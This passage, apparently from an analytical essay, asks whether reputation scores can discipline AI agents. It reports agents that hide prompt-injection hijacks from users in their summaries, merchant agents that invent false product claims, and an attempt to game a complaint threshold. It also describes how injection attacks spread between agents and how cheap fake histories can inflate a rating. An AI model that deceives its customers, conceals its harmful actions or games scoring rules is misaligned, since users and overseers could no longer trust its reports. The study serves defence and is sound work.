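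*Reputation in Continuous-Time Games* (Faingold and Sannikov, 2011) presents the same main results in more general form and adds versions with occasional clear signals and several committed types. For AI agents, a committed type could be an operator who installs an honest configuration and never changes it. Customers may be unable to tell this operator from one who will change the configuration when it becomes profitable, so the second operator has a reason to behave like the first.

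These results apply to an idealised limit that an agent acting 1,000 times a minute hasn't reached. Customers in the model also respond only to aggregate outcomes and can't sue, demand a refund or inspect the configuration. The theory gives good reason to doubt that faster updates alone will make an agent's operator behave better, but it doesn't show that fast reputation systems must fail.

### What speed can improve

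A faster agent can collect the ratings needed to predict its performance sooner. Suppose a buyer wants to know whether an agent succeeds in 98% or 99% of its jobs. After about 800 ratings, the typical sampling error is half a percentage point, which is small enough to be useful. An agent that does ten jobs a day needs 80 days to collect that many ratings, while one that does 1,000 jobs a minute needs 48 seconds. The faster agent could collect 933 ratings, the size of Cairn's entire test collection, in less than a minute.

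Ratings have to arrive as quickly as the jobs, and human customers can't write 1,000 reviews a minute. Cairn's small judge model is better suited to that pace. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the model reads an excerpt of each tool's result, and Cairn receives the ratings in batches.

Automatic ratings could shorten the feedback delay from days to seconds for immediately visible failures, such as a tool that returns an error. They help less with failures that appear later. A judge that sees only an excerpt of newly written code can't predict a crash next month, so 1,000 favourable ratings may arrive long before the first accurate one.

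Ratings from the same minute are also less informative than the same number spread over several weeks, because they probably describe one configuration doing one kind of job under the same conditions. They can show very precisely how the agent behaved in that minute, but not how it copes with a heavier load, a different customer or an update to its model.

### Counting days instead of payments

Ramji and colleagues tested a simple way to prevent bursts from dominating a score. In one version of Anduin, they set each link's capacity by the number of calendar days on which the buyer paid, rather than the amount paid. A thousand payments in one minute then count as one day of trade, while ten payments on ten separate days count as ten.

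The table shows how well the amplified flow rating predicted which provider buyers chose next. "Pairwise accuracy" is the chance that the rating placed the chosen provider above a random alternative, with ties counting as half.

| What determines a link's capacity | Pairwise accuracy | Buyer's next choice ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Money paid | 85.9% | 22.5% |
| Money paid plus fees | 86.9% | 22.8% |
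| Logarithm of money paid | 86.2% | 23.6% |
| Number of payments | 87.7% | 23.5% |
| Number of days with a payment | 88.1% | 25.5% |

Weighting links by money does worst because one large purchase can determine a link's weight. On 59% of the links, a single payment made up more than 90% of the weight. Counting days does best, perhaps because a customer who returns on another day has had time to see whether the service was useful.

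The increase from 22.8% to 25.5% means about 22 more correct predictions among 813 buyers, or about 16 more than simply counting payments. These differences are small. Shortening the period of past data from 45 to 30 days changed the standard version's accuracy by more, from 21.2% to 24.7%. The result is encouraging but needs confirmation with other data.

Ramji and colleagues left this version out of their main comparison of attack costs because they couldn't express its protection in dollars. To add one day of trade to a link, an attacker has to pay a fee and wait until the next day. The fee can be counted in dollars, but there is no obvious way to convert a day of waiting into an amount comparable with the money spent under the other versions.

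The attack costs little money. A fake customer could pay one cent a day to a provider that the buyer already uses and another cent a day to the attacker's own provider. After 30 days, both links would have a capacity of 30. At 1.7 cents per transaction, the fees would come to $1.02, and the attacker would also lose the 30 cents paid to the honest provider. Apart from this $1.32 cost, the only protection is the 30-day wait.

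The wait deters some attackers more than others. Someone who wants to exploit a sudden opportunity, or return immediately after losing a good reputation, can't get a 30-day history overnight unless somebody sells one. A patient attacker loses little, since at an interest rate of 10% a year, receiving $10,000 a month late costs about $82. The attacker can also prepare 1,000 fake customers in the same 30 days, because all the names age at the same time. Waiting gives investigators more time to notice the fake customers, but it doesn't limit how many the attacker can create.

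A rating system could apply the same idea by counting at most one rating per customer per day toward an agent's score, with a complaint immediately replacing that customer's earlier praise. A thousand good ratings from one customer in a minute would then produce a Beta score of 0.67 instead of 0.999. If the agent harmed 1,000 customers, their complaints could still lower its score within minutes. The cap would not stop an attacker with 1,000 names from posting 1,000 ratings in a minute.

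## What is a good record worth if the agent can be hijacked mid-conversation?

In the frauds described so far, the operator who built up an agent's good record also chose when to abuse it. Prompt injection lets a stranger abuse that record by taking over an honest agent with a few lines of text and using up the trust its operator earned over years.

### Why a model can take data for instructions

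Prompt injection works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text. Markers show where each part begins, and developers train models to prioritize instructions from the operator and the customer. But the model learned this priority only from examples, and a sentence in an email can still affect its output as if the customer had written it.

Early websites had a similar problem because they pasted visitors' text directly into database commands, so a visitor could type a command of their own. Programmers now send the command and the visitor's text separately, and the database never executes the text. Language models have no equivalent separation, and adding one is hard because agents often need to act on what they read. An email assistant should move a meeting when a colleague emails to ask, but it shouldn't send out the payroll file when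 a stranger does.

Hu and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Wolf and colleagues that if a model has any chance of behaving in a certain way, some prompt will trigger that behaviour. Such a prompt may be very hard to find, so we can't infer from the proof how often attacks succeed. OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In *Deliverance AI says banks stay accountable when their AI agents fail*, Constantin (2026) quotes the company's head, Mick McNeil, as saying that no vendor can honestly promise to catch every injection.

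A hijack normally ends with the conversation. It can last longer if the attacker gets a false fact or an instruction into the agent's memory, because the agent may retrieve it weeks later while working for someone else. IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* reports that most demonstrations of this so far have come from security researchers. Hu and colleagues cite a 2025 demonstration that planted false memories with a 98.2% success rate.

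### How often do attacks succeed?

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition with a $40,000 prize pool. The lead researchers work at Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses. Their co-authors come from the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart, and several developers whose models were included.

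Each scenario gave an agent an ordinary job and let the participant control one piece of what it read. An attack normally succeeded only if the agent did a specified harm and hid this from the user in its final answer. In one scenario, the participant had to get the agent to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. After removing duplicates, Dziemian and colleagues counted 271,588 attempts by 464 people on 13 models. Of these attempts, 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

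Even the most resistant model failed in 13 of the 37 scored scenarios. The number of successful attacks grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts throughout the competition, so participants don't seem to have been running out of attacks that worked.

Dziemian and colleagues regard these rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind. Participants saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to make the agent take, whereas a real attacker usually has to guess both. But participants could plant only one text and couldn't follow it up, and most of the rates exclude hijacks that the agent revealed in its final answer.

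In July 2026, Anthropic published newer figures in its system card for Claude Opus 5 (a report on the model's abilities and risks). In two of the tests, an automated attacker had already practised on the same scenarios. In the browser test, the attacks came from professional testers.

| Setting | Scenarios and attempts | Success without extra safeguards | Success with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 40 scenarios, 200 attempts each | 0.56% (in 13 scenarios) | 0.18% (in 4) |
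| Using a computer through its screen | 14 scenarios, 200 attempts each | 0.54% (in 1) | 0.25% (in 1) |
| Browsing the web | 129 scenarios, 10 attempts each | 3.70% (in 11) | 0% (in none) |

The safeguards are separate programs that look for planted instructions in what the agent reads. In the browser test, another program also checked what the agent was about to do. The previous model, Claude Opus 4.8, had failed in 31.5% of the unprotected browser attempts, so the failure rate can fall sharply between versions.

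Anthropic also ran 1,130 attacks from a later Gray Swan competition, chosen because they had worked on several models. A single attempt against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0%. For OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol, the figures were 3.1% and 20.0%. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this comparison, although it didn't write the attacks.

Older results look much worse, but they are hard to compare with newer ones. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition with about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models. Instructions planted in outside material succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for instructions typed directly to the agent. Both rates must leave out many attempts, because they are higher than the overall rate of 3.4% (about 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts). Anthropic has since stopped reporting results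 on the benchmark built from that competition, where its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases.

### Why a clean record gives little warning

Suppose an agent has completed 10,000 jobs without a hijack. If every job carries the same independent risk *p*, the chance of such a clean run is

(1 − *p*)^10,000.

This falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.0003, so we can be 95% confident that the risk is below 3 in 10,000. For any large number *n* of clean jobs, the upper bound on the risk is about 3/*n*.

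The bound applies only to jobs like those already in the record. Suppose an agent follows one planted instruction in ten, and one job in 1,000 has contained such an instruction. Its risk per job has been 1 in 10,000, so it had a 37% chance of finishing 10,000 jobs without a hijack. If it did, its Beta score would be 0.9999, the same as that of an agent that never follows planted instructions and has completed as many jobs. But an attacker who plants an instruction in each of its next 50 jobs would have a 99.5% chance of hijacking it at least once.

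Much lower rates also add up over many interactions. If one attack in 1,000 succeeds, the chance of at least one hijack in 1,000 exposed interactions is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or 63%. The table shows the same calculation for other rates, including the two single-attempt figures from Anthropic's comparison.

| Success rate per attack | 10 attacks | 100 attacks | 1,000 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
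| 0.2% (Claude Opus 5) | 2% | 18% | 86% |
| 3.1% (GPT 5.6 Sol) | 27% | 96% | nearly 100% |

If an agent does 1,000 jobs a minute, one in every 1,000 jobs contains an attack, and 0.2% of attacks succeed, the agent would be hijacked about every eight hours.

The table assumes that attacks are independent, which fits attacks on many different jobs better than repeated attempts on one. VentureBeat reports that in tests from February 2026, a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model was operating a computer through its screen. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 98% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts, but the measured rate was 78.6% after 200, probably because some scenarios were easy to attack and no attempt succeeded in others.

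The same reasoning applies to the browser result that The Decoder reported under the headline that Opus 5 may have solved the problem. It is safer to count the 129 scenarios than the individual attempts, because ten attempts in one scenario are not independent. Zero failures in 129 scenarios is compatible with a failure rate of up to 2.3%, and that limit applies only to scenarios and attacks like those in the test.

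An agent's score may not fall after a hijack. In the competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and in about half of these its final answer also met the requirements for concealment. Claude Opus 4.5 met them in about a quarter of the cases where it took the harmful action. A customer who receives a normal-looking summary will probably leave a good rating. The agent's action log may contain the evidence, but Dziemian and colleagues consider these logs too long and complicated for most people to check.

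A high score may even increase the risk of an attack. Customers entrust more money to highly rated agents, which makes them better targets. An agent's record from when it handled small sums and nobody bothered to attack it may therefore be a poor guide to how it will behave once it handles larger ones.

Checking an agent's current behaviour, as MiniRep does, can help when its record can't reveal a hijacking. But Zhang and colleagues tested MiniRep on agents that were themselves malicious, and a hijacked honest agent may show different signs.

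Some harmful tools never had a good record. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* describes a study by Ox Security, a security vendor, of 542,207 open-source software components between July and October 2026. Prompt injection or similar tampering appeared in 22% of the suspicious MCP servers, which connect agents to outside services. Ox also reports that 82% were malicious in the first version it saw, so it had no clean version to compare them with. The 22% figure covers only components that Ox had already flagged, so it doesn't show how often an ordinary agent encounters an attack.

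### How a trusted name carries an attack further

A good score makes counterparties more willing to read an agent's messages and act on them, even after a hijack, when the attacker is writing those messages. Hu and colleagues therefore call reputation an "attack amplifier" and cite 2024 work by Lee and Tiwari in which a hijacked agent passes the attack on to other agents.

A simple model shows how much the score could matter. Suppose that a hijacked agent sends the attacker's text to 50 other agents, and that an agent that reads the text has a 3% chance of falling for it. If 90% of agents read messages from a highly rated sender, each hijack leads to

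50 × 0.9 × 0.03 = 1.35

further hijacks on average, and the attack can keep growing. If only 10% read messages from an unrated sender, the figure is 0.15 and the attack soon dies out. I chose these numbers for illustration, but as with an infectious disease, growth depends on whether the average is above or below 1.

Once an attack spreads from one company's agents to another's, nobody may be able to stop all of it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes settings by how much authority the participants share. A company that runs every agent in a system can shut them all down. Companies on a common platform can agree on rules. The open internet has no central authority, and it is also where counterparties are most likely to need reputation scores for strangers.

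An attack can also reach many agents without spreading from one to another. Anthropic notes that one text on a public web page can compromise any agent that processes it, without the attacker choosing a victim. Agents that run on the same model are likely to share the weakness. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models where they had first worked, at least half worked again.

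This makes losses happen together. Suppose one planted text in 500 can hijack a certain model, and does so half the time. The average success rate is then 1 in 1,000. If 1,000 agents on this model each read a different text, there will be about one hijack. If they all read the same text, there will usually be no hijacks, but one time in 500 there will be about 500. All 1,000 agents may have perfect scores until that happens, and a customer who splits her work among ten of them gains little protection.

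Using several models helps less against the strongest attacks. Dziemian and colleagues took 2,679 successful attacks and reran them on 15 models. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the more vulnerable models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. But the 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. One group of nearly identical attack texts worked on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios.

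### Should a hijack count against the agent?

Suppose a hijacked agent sends a customer's payment to a thief. Lowering the agent's score seems unfair to an operator who did nothing wrong, but leaving it unchanged hides a weakness from the next customer.

Counting hijacks against an agent's record gives its operator a reason to protect it. In Anthropic's coding test, extra safeguards reduced the attack success rate from 0.56% to 0.18%. An operator who added them would get about two thirds fewer bad ratings from such attacks. If the platform left every hijack out of the record, the safeguards would not improve the operator's score.

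Luck weakens this incentive, though. After 100 attacks, 84% of agents with the safeguards would still have a clean record, but so would 57% of those without them. Customers would need to see about 1,000 attacks per agent before the records clearly reflected the difference in care, and few agents will face that many without an expensive loss.

If hijacks count against an agent's score, a rival can also ruin that score without writing any false reviews. The rival plants text where the agent will read it while working for other people. If 0.2% of attempts succeed, one hijack takes 500 attempts on average, but a page that the agent visits often can supply them without further work by the rival. The complaints then come from real customers who paid, so the defences against fake ratings don't remove them.

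The damage from one complaint depends on the scoring formula. After 10,000 good ratings, a plain Beta score falls only from 0.9999 to 0.9998. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, which gives older ratings less weight, it falls from 0.92 to 0.83. A score that reacts quickly when an agent turns bad also lets a saboteur do more damage to the agent's reputation with each hijack.

If the platform forgives hijacks, dishonest operators will claim to have suffered them. Take the earlier condition for honesty, in which cheating brings a gain *g* and a bad mark costs a premium *p* on each of the next *n* sales. If a false plea succeeds with probability *h*, honesty pays only when

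(1 − *h*) × *n* × *p* > *g*.

The postcard dealer could keep one buyer's $14.99, but losing the premium on 13 later sales was enough to outweigh that gain. It would take 25 such sales if half of all pleas succeeded, and 122 if 90% did.

Demanding evidence only partly solves this. An operator could arrange for someone to plant the text, let the agent read it, and then produce a genuine log of the injection. The platform would have to find out who planted the text and who received the money. That investigation may be worthwhile for a $50,000 theft, but not for a one-cent payment.

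More broadly, Hu and colleagues fear that reputation moves responsibility away from operators, whom a regulator could reach, to a score that nobody is responsible for. They also warn of the opposite mistake, blaming one person for a whole chain of agents they barely control. According to Constantin, McNeil holds that banks stay accountable when their agents fail. That position suits a vendor, but it also gives the bank's customers someone to turn to.

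The platform can resolve part of the dilemma by separating prediction from blame. Someone deciding whether to hire the agent tomorrow wants to know whether another hijack is likely, and an innocent operator's agent is as easy to hijack again as a guilty operator's. The forecast should therefore include every confirmed hijack until the operator fixes the weakness and someone else verifies the fix. The platform can investigate before it imposes fines or bans. The separation isn't complete, because an innocent operator still loses business when the forecast gets worse, and a saboteur can still cause that loss.

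Courts face a loosely similar problem with defendants who have dissociative identity disorder, a condition in which a person has two or more distinct personality states with gaps in memory between them. Hu and colleagues describe three approaches from legal scholarship: treat each personality as a separate person, treat the personalities as symptoms of an illness, or hold the body responsible whichever personality was in control. Courts have not settled on any of them. Recording every hijack against the agent's name resembles the third approach. But in a hijack an outsider wrote the instructions, so account theft is probably a closer comparison.

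### Where the likeness to a stolen account ends

A thief who obtains the password of an eBay seller with a long record can list goods under the seller's name, collect payments and ship nothing. The buyers relied on an accurate score, and their bad ratings go to the seller, who didn't cheat them. Likewise, a hijacked agent's record is accurate, but someone else now controls the agent.

Hu and colleagues address the objection that reviews work in marketplaces. They reply that manufacturers are liable for defects and that their products don't silently change. Stolen accounts complicate this reply, because even in an ordinary human market, the person behind an account can change abruptly while the name stays the same. A few thefts don't make everyone else's ratings useless. Their effect depends on how common they are, how much a thief can take before someone notices, and whether the platform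 can repair the record afterwards. Hijacked agents are a harder case on each of these points.

A password thief usually logs in from an unfamiliar device or place, which the platform can detect, and may lock the owner out, which gives the owner a reason to complain. A hijacked agent acts from its usual server and signs payments with its usual key, so its operator may notice nothing. The valid signature shows which agent made the payment, but not whose instructions the agent was following.

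The platform can also return a stolen account to its owner by resetting the password, then remove the ratings from the period between the theft and the reset. But an agent may serve hundreds of customers at once and be hijacked in only one of those conversations, so no single period separates the attacker's deals from the operator's. When the conversation ends, the agent returns to normal without being repaired, and the text that hijacked it may work again the next day. If the attacker has altered the agent's memory, the problem continues into new conversations.

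The largest difference between a stolen account and a hijacked agent is scale. A stolen password normally opens one account, or a few if the owner has reused it, while one planted text can hijack thousands of agents run by unrelated operators. An investigator can clear a single seller's name by looking at that seller's case alone, but after an attack that hits many agents using the same popular model, a platform may have to review the records of every agent that runs on that model.

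### Can counterparties rate resistance instead?

Defenders of reputation systems can reply that resistance to prompt injection is a lasting trait. If so, a platform could test agents for it and publish the result beside the ordinary reputation score, as car buyers can check both crash-test results and owners' reviews.

The competition supports this idea. The least resistant model failed 17 times as often as the most resistant one, and the models' ranking stayed largely the same as attempts accumulated. Dziemian and colleagues found no clear relationship between resistance and general ability (*r* = −0.31, *p* = 0.3), so a customer couldn't simply infer resistance from how well an agent does its work. A resistance test would therefore add information that ordinary ratings don't contain.

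An agent's speed also makes it faster to test for resistance to attacks. Showing with 95% confidence that an agent falls for fewer than one attack in 1,000 requires about 3,000 independent attacks that all fail. An agent that handles 1,000 jobs a minute could finish this test in three minutes, if the tester has 3,000 sufficiently different attacks.

Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers retrained a small model on successful attacks from two automated tools, one of which had produced 7,132 and the other 4,282. At worst, the version trained on the larger collection failed 19 of 40 difficult test tasks, and the version trained on the smaller one failed 11. The researchers think the larger collection consisted mainly of rewordings of a few attacks. Forty tasks are a small sample, but the same pattern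 appeared in three of their four setups. An operator's claim that an agent has withstood thousands of attacks therefore means little unless the attacks differ in kind.

A published test also becomes less reliable over time, as developers train against known attacks and attackers look for new ones. Anthropic warns that fixed sets of attacks can give a false sense of security, which is why it also uses attackers that adapt to the model. A platform could do the same and keep its newest attacks secret, but it would have to repeat the test regularly, and a secret test is harder for outsiders to check.

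The results also depend on the setting. In Anthropic's unprotected browser test, Claude Mythos 5 failed in 29.7% of attempts and Claude Sonnet 5 in 0.93%. When the models used a computer through its screen, the order reversed, with 0.82% for Mythos 5 and 2.25% for Sonnet 5. The screen-based test had only 14 scenarios, so the reversal is uncertain, but the browser gap is large. Safeguards reduced both models' browser failure rates to zero. A rating for "an agent that runs on Mythos 5" would be of little use unless it also covered the tools and safeguards around the model, and an operator can change these without telling anyone.

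Testing for resistance alone would also reward agents that stop working whenever something looks suspicious. In the experiment Help Net Security describes, a detector called PromptGuard blocked slightly more attacks than the researchers' own method. But it also removed the emails and documents the agent needed, and the agent finished only 16.19% of its users' tasks while under attack. A useful rating would include both how many attacks an agent resists and how much of its work it still completes.

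With both figures, a counterparty could at least estimate the risk in dollars. Suppose one job in 1,000 contains an attack and a hijack costs $10,000. At the 0.2% rate for a single attempt on Claude Opus 5, the expected loss is two cents per job. At GPT 5.6 Sol's 3.1%, it is 31 cents. For a job that costs a few dollars, that difference could decide which agent to hire.

The least reliable number in this calculation is the share of jobs attacked, one in 1,000, because attackers determine it. If they learn that an agent handles $10,000 at a time and plant text in one job in ten, the expected loss rises to $2 per job at the lower rate and $31 at the higher one, even though the agent is as resistant as before. Limiting what the agent may spend would reduce the loss from each hijack, regardless of how often attackers try.

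## Does the threat of a bad reputation change how an AI agent behaves?

A test of an agent's resistance to hijacking is useful even if a falling score doesn't change the agent. But reputation can discipline behavior only if someone or something behaves better for fear of a bad rating. Hu and colleagues argue that this can't happen inside an AI agent, which is one of their main reasons for calling reputation "structurally inapplicable" to such agents.

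### Why punishment might not work

They go through four purposes of punishment set out by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart: deterrence, retribution, incapacitation and rehabilitation.

Hu and colleagues argue that deterrence fails because training fixes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. The model then uses the same weights for every job, whatever happened in the last one. An agent can keep notes in an external memory, but its operator can erase them. The researchers imagine a "virtual jail", in which the prompt tells an agent that it has been punished for misconduct. The agent may write something contrite, but the lesson disappears when the context resets.

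Incapacitation fails because an operator can replace a banned agent with an identical copy in seconds. Retraining doesn't count as rehabilitation, since engineers are repairing the agent rather than helping it grow morally. Retribution requires someone who can suffer, but a buyer who only wants her parcel to arrive doesn't need retribution.

The usual answer is to punish the operator instead. Hu and colleagues accept that this works for today's commercial services, whose operators are identifiable, but expect it to work less well over time. As agents hire other agents, responsibility becomes harder to assign. Eventually some agents may have no operator, because another agent launched them, their owner abandoned them, or they earn enough to pay for their own computing.

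### RepuNet: cooperation with and without reputation

Researchers nevertheless report several experiments in which AI agents behaved better when their reputation was at stake. Ren, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, built a system called RepuNet for groups of language-model agents. After each encounter, an agent writes an opinion of its partner, with a score from −1 to 1, and another of how it thinks it is seen by others. It can pass its opinions on as gossip, and it decides whether it wants to meet the partner again.

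Twenty agents running on GPT-4o mini played three games:

- In a prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators earn 3 each and two defectors earn 1 each. A defector who meets a cooperator earns 5 and leaves the cooperator with nothing.
- In an energy-saving programme, joining is inconvenient for the agent but benefits the community.
- In an investment game, one agent's money doubles in the hands of another, who can share it as promised or break the agreement.

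Ren and colleagues ran each game five times and ended each run once cooperation had stabilised, so the number of rounds varied. The table gives average cooperation over the last five rounds.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RepuNet | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputations without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip without reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

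In a longer version of the paper with the same title, Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) repeated the prisoner's dilemma with two other models. Cooperation rose from 10% to 95% with Qwen3 plus and from 25% to 95% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

That version also includes the agents' instructions. Ten of the twenty were told to be altruistic and ten to be self-interested. If all agents played equally often, the self-interested ones must have cooperated at least 86% of the time under full RepuNet, even if the altruistic ones always cooperated. So RepuNet probably changed how the self-interested agents behaved, as well as helping other agents avoid them.

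It's harder to tell which part of RepuNet caused this. Its agents could drop bad partners, but they also kept writing about how others saw them, and that alone might prompt a language model to act more considerately. The experiment had no comparison group of agents that wrote about something equally sociable but had nothing at stake.

Hu and colleagues object that RepuNet works only because its agents keep the same identities and configurations and face no attackers. The experiment does have those conditions, so we can infer less from its result about an open market. But the objection doesn't explain why agents with frozen weights responded to reputation.

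### Does cooperation depend on the future?

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents cooperate because a good reputation benefits them. In the main game, a donor can give up an amount *c* so that a recipient gains a larger amount *b*. No pair meets twice, so the recipient can never return the favour. But the donor becomes a recipient in the next round, and its new partner may have heard how it behaved.

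Let *γ* be the value today of receiving 1 in the next round. If a donor who refuses can expect refusal in return, donating pays when

*γ* × *b* ≥ *c*, or *γ* ≥ *c*/*b*.

With *c* = 1 and *b* = 4, future gains must be worth at least a quarter as much as present ones. Nowak and Sigmund's threshold uses the same ratio, *c*/*b*.

The researchers tested eight language models and instructed every agent to pursue its own interest. When recipients could not publicly describe what donors had done, agents running on six of the models never donated, and agents on the other two donated 8% and 36% of the time. When recipients could gossip in this way, donation rates ranged from 60% to 100%.

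If the agents know when the game will end, a purely selfish donor has no reason to give in the last round, so it has no reason to give in the round before, and so on back to the start. In this version, models built for step-by-step reasoning mostly refused to donate even with gossip, while some ordinary chat models kept giving. In the endless version, cooperation generally rose with *γ*, especially among the reasoning models.

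Economists would call this deterrence, because the reasoning models cooperated when a bad reputation would put them at a disadvantage and mostly stopped when it wouldn't. The effect didn't require suffering or any change to the models' weights.

However, the agents were responding largely to an endless future that existed only in their instructions, since the reported totals imply that each agent made only four decisions as a donor. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) similarly argues that cooperation in this experiment relies on social reasoning the models had acquired in training. An agent can therefore respond to the threat of a bad reputation on its first job, but it may ignore that threat if its operator leaves it out of the prompt.

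Zhu and colleagues did include attackers. In one test, an agent always refused to donate, and the others gave it less and less as reports spread. In another, two agents never donated, praised each other and slandered everyone else, yet with most models the regular agents earned more than the attackers. All these agents kept their names throughout, so an attacker couldn't escape its record.

### What a falling score did to dishonest merchants

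Unlike a donor in that game, which knows exactly which choice will damage its reputation, a merchant that loses customers has to work out why. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies AI agents that act as merchants and write product listings. Each merchant knows some of its product's true features, can see its rivals' listings, and can invent further features, such as "fully waterproof", to attract buyers. Even when merchants were told to be honest, between 63% and 80% of the features they added under competitive pressure were false.

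The simulated platform never learns which claims are false. It sees only the complaint rate *D*, which includes some mistaken complaints, and lowers a merchant's reputation *r* (between 0 and 1) by

*k* × (1 + 3.6 × *r*) × max(0, *D* − 0.075),

where *k* sets the overall severity. Complaint rates up to 7.5% cost nothing, which protects honest sellers from mistaken complaints. Above that, a merchant with a perfect reputation loses 4.6 times as much as one with none, because buyers are less likely to question what a trusted seller claims. Honest merchants kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 96% under a Beta score and 91% under a strong flat penalty.

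To find out whether the penalty changed the merchants' behaviour, the researchers ran markets of 30 merchants for six rounds, with 30 different markets and four language models. They compared four conditions:

- no penalty
- no penalty, but an occasional neutral note in the merchant's prompt
- the penalty with the same neutral note
- the penalty with a note that told the merchant, after its score fell, to watch its reputation and sales and reconsider what might have reduced them

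With the penalty alone, merchants saw their star ratings fall and sold less, but they kept inventing features at about the same rate. Only the note about reputation clearly reduced false claims, although it never mentioned honesty. When the merchant kept the note for the remaining rounds, the share of false claims fell by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two models that had lied most, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3. It fell by between 17 and 34 points for GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had lied less.

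The improvement didn't last without persistent memory. The note disappeared once the score recovered, and the merchants started lying again until the score fell again. This is close to what Hu and colleagues predict with their virtual jail.

Yang and colleagues interpret the result as honesty out of self-interest, because merchants lied freely when there was no penalty. I'm less sure, since they also report that a note shown in every round made merchants honest even without a penalty. The wording can evidently work without any real loss, so the penalty may have mattered mainly because it determined when the merchant read that wording.

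Simply explaining in the prompt how false claims, reputation and sales are linked was much less effective. Merchants wrote more about correcting themselves, but about half of their added claims were still false. A platform that judged them by their stated reasoning would have overestimated how much they had reformed.

The researchers also told some merchants to exploit the penalty by keeping complaints just below the threshold. These merchants misjudged the limit, drew too many complaints and lost their reputations. A merchant that calculated perfectly could have misled about 2.3% of buyers without penalty. All the models in these experiments date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may calculate better.

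### Where the lesson is stored

The experiments are compatible with the argument from frozen weights, because an agent can respond to a score it reads today and not remember it tomorrow. The score can change how the agent behaves on its next job only if the score, or a lesson drawn from it, reaches the agent again before that job.

Platforms can also store that information outside the agent's memory, in ratings that the operator can't erase and that a new copy of the agent can look up before it starts work. If 1,000 copies share one name, all of them can learn of a complaint about one, whereas the rest of a company may never hear about one employee's bad experience. The weak point is the operator, who decides whether the agent sees its rating and what the prompt tells it to do about it. An operator who profits from false claims has little reason to include the note that made the merchants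 honest.

Training can make the response last longer by changing the weights. *Gossip Agents* (Wu and Silva, 2026) describes simple agents, not language models, that learn by trial and error in games where one agent's greed harms the group. The agents' opinions of one another affect the reward they learn from. In a game about harvesting apples that grow back only if some are left, spreading those opinions led to larger harvests and less conflict. Because the designers made reputation part of the reward, the experiment doesn't show whether agents would learn to protect their reputations if reputation affected only their sales.

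Hu and colleagues argue that letting AI agents keep learning after release might partly solve the memory problem but would make their behaviour less stable, so past ratings would predict less. This objection has some force, because an agent that learns from complaints might learn to avoid detection instead of misconduct. But punishment is meant to change behaviour, so a drop in the predictive value of past ratings can be a sign that it worked. When eBay's poorly rated sellers improved after 2008, their old ratings also became worse predictors.

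### Deterring the operator

Companies protect their reputations even though they have no body and can't feel pain. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the people behind every company, because shareholders can lose money, executives can be prosecuted and employees can lose their jobs. That's true, but most AI agents today also have people behind them. If customers leave, the operator loses income and can rewrite the agent's prompt, switch models or add safeguards. A bad rating can therefore change how the agent behaves even if the agent doesn't care about it.

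The link between agents and their operators may weaken, but operators who are hard to find are a bigger problem for courts than for ratings, provided that a new name costs enough to discourage them from replacing a badly rated one. A court has to identify the operator before it can impose a fine, but a bad rating can cost an anonymous operator money as long as future income depends on the agent's name. eBay sellers, for example, have long traded under pseudonyms.

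An AI travel agent may also get a bad rating for a mistake made by the payment agent it hired. Its operator can still respond by choosing better subcontractors, as a builder does after hiring a careless electrician. This works only if the operator can tell which subcontractor failed.

An agent with no operator is the hardest case, because there is nobody to repair it. A bad reputation could still cut off the income that pays for its computing. This would stop the agent, though not deter it, unless it has already copied itself under another name.

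Hu and colleagues discuss the "algorithmic corporation" of Arbel and co-authors (2026), a legal proposal meant to keep a responsible party in place. AI systems would run such a company and people would own it. The company could hold property, sign contracts and appear in court. It would have assets to lose, and its owners would bear the loss. Hu and colleagues see the proposal as a useful complement to their argument, but point out that it rearranges liability and leaves the agent itself as indifferent to reputation as before.

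Ratings discipline an operator more strongly when it has more business to lose. Suppose an agent earns $1 on each of 500 jobs a month and would lose a fifth of those jobs if its rating fell. The operator would lose $100 a month, so a $300 repair that avoids the loss pays for itself in three months. But the median agent with x402 income on Base had earned $0.70 in total when Xiong and colleagues examined it, which is too little to justify an hour of an operator's time.

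The three experiments with language-model agents measure how the agents themselves respond. None includes an operator who can change an agent after losing business, although reputation seems most likely to have a lasting effect through such changes.

### Sorting agents that nobody can discipline

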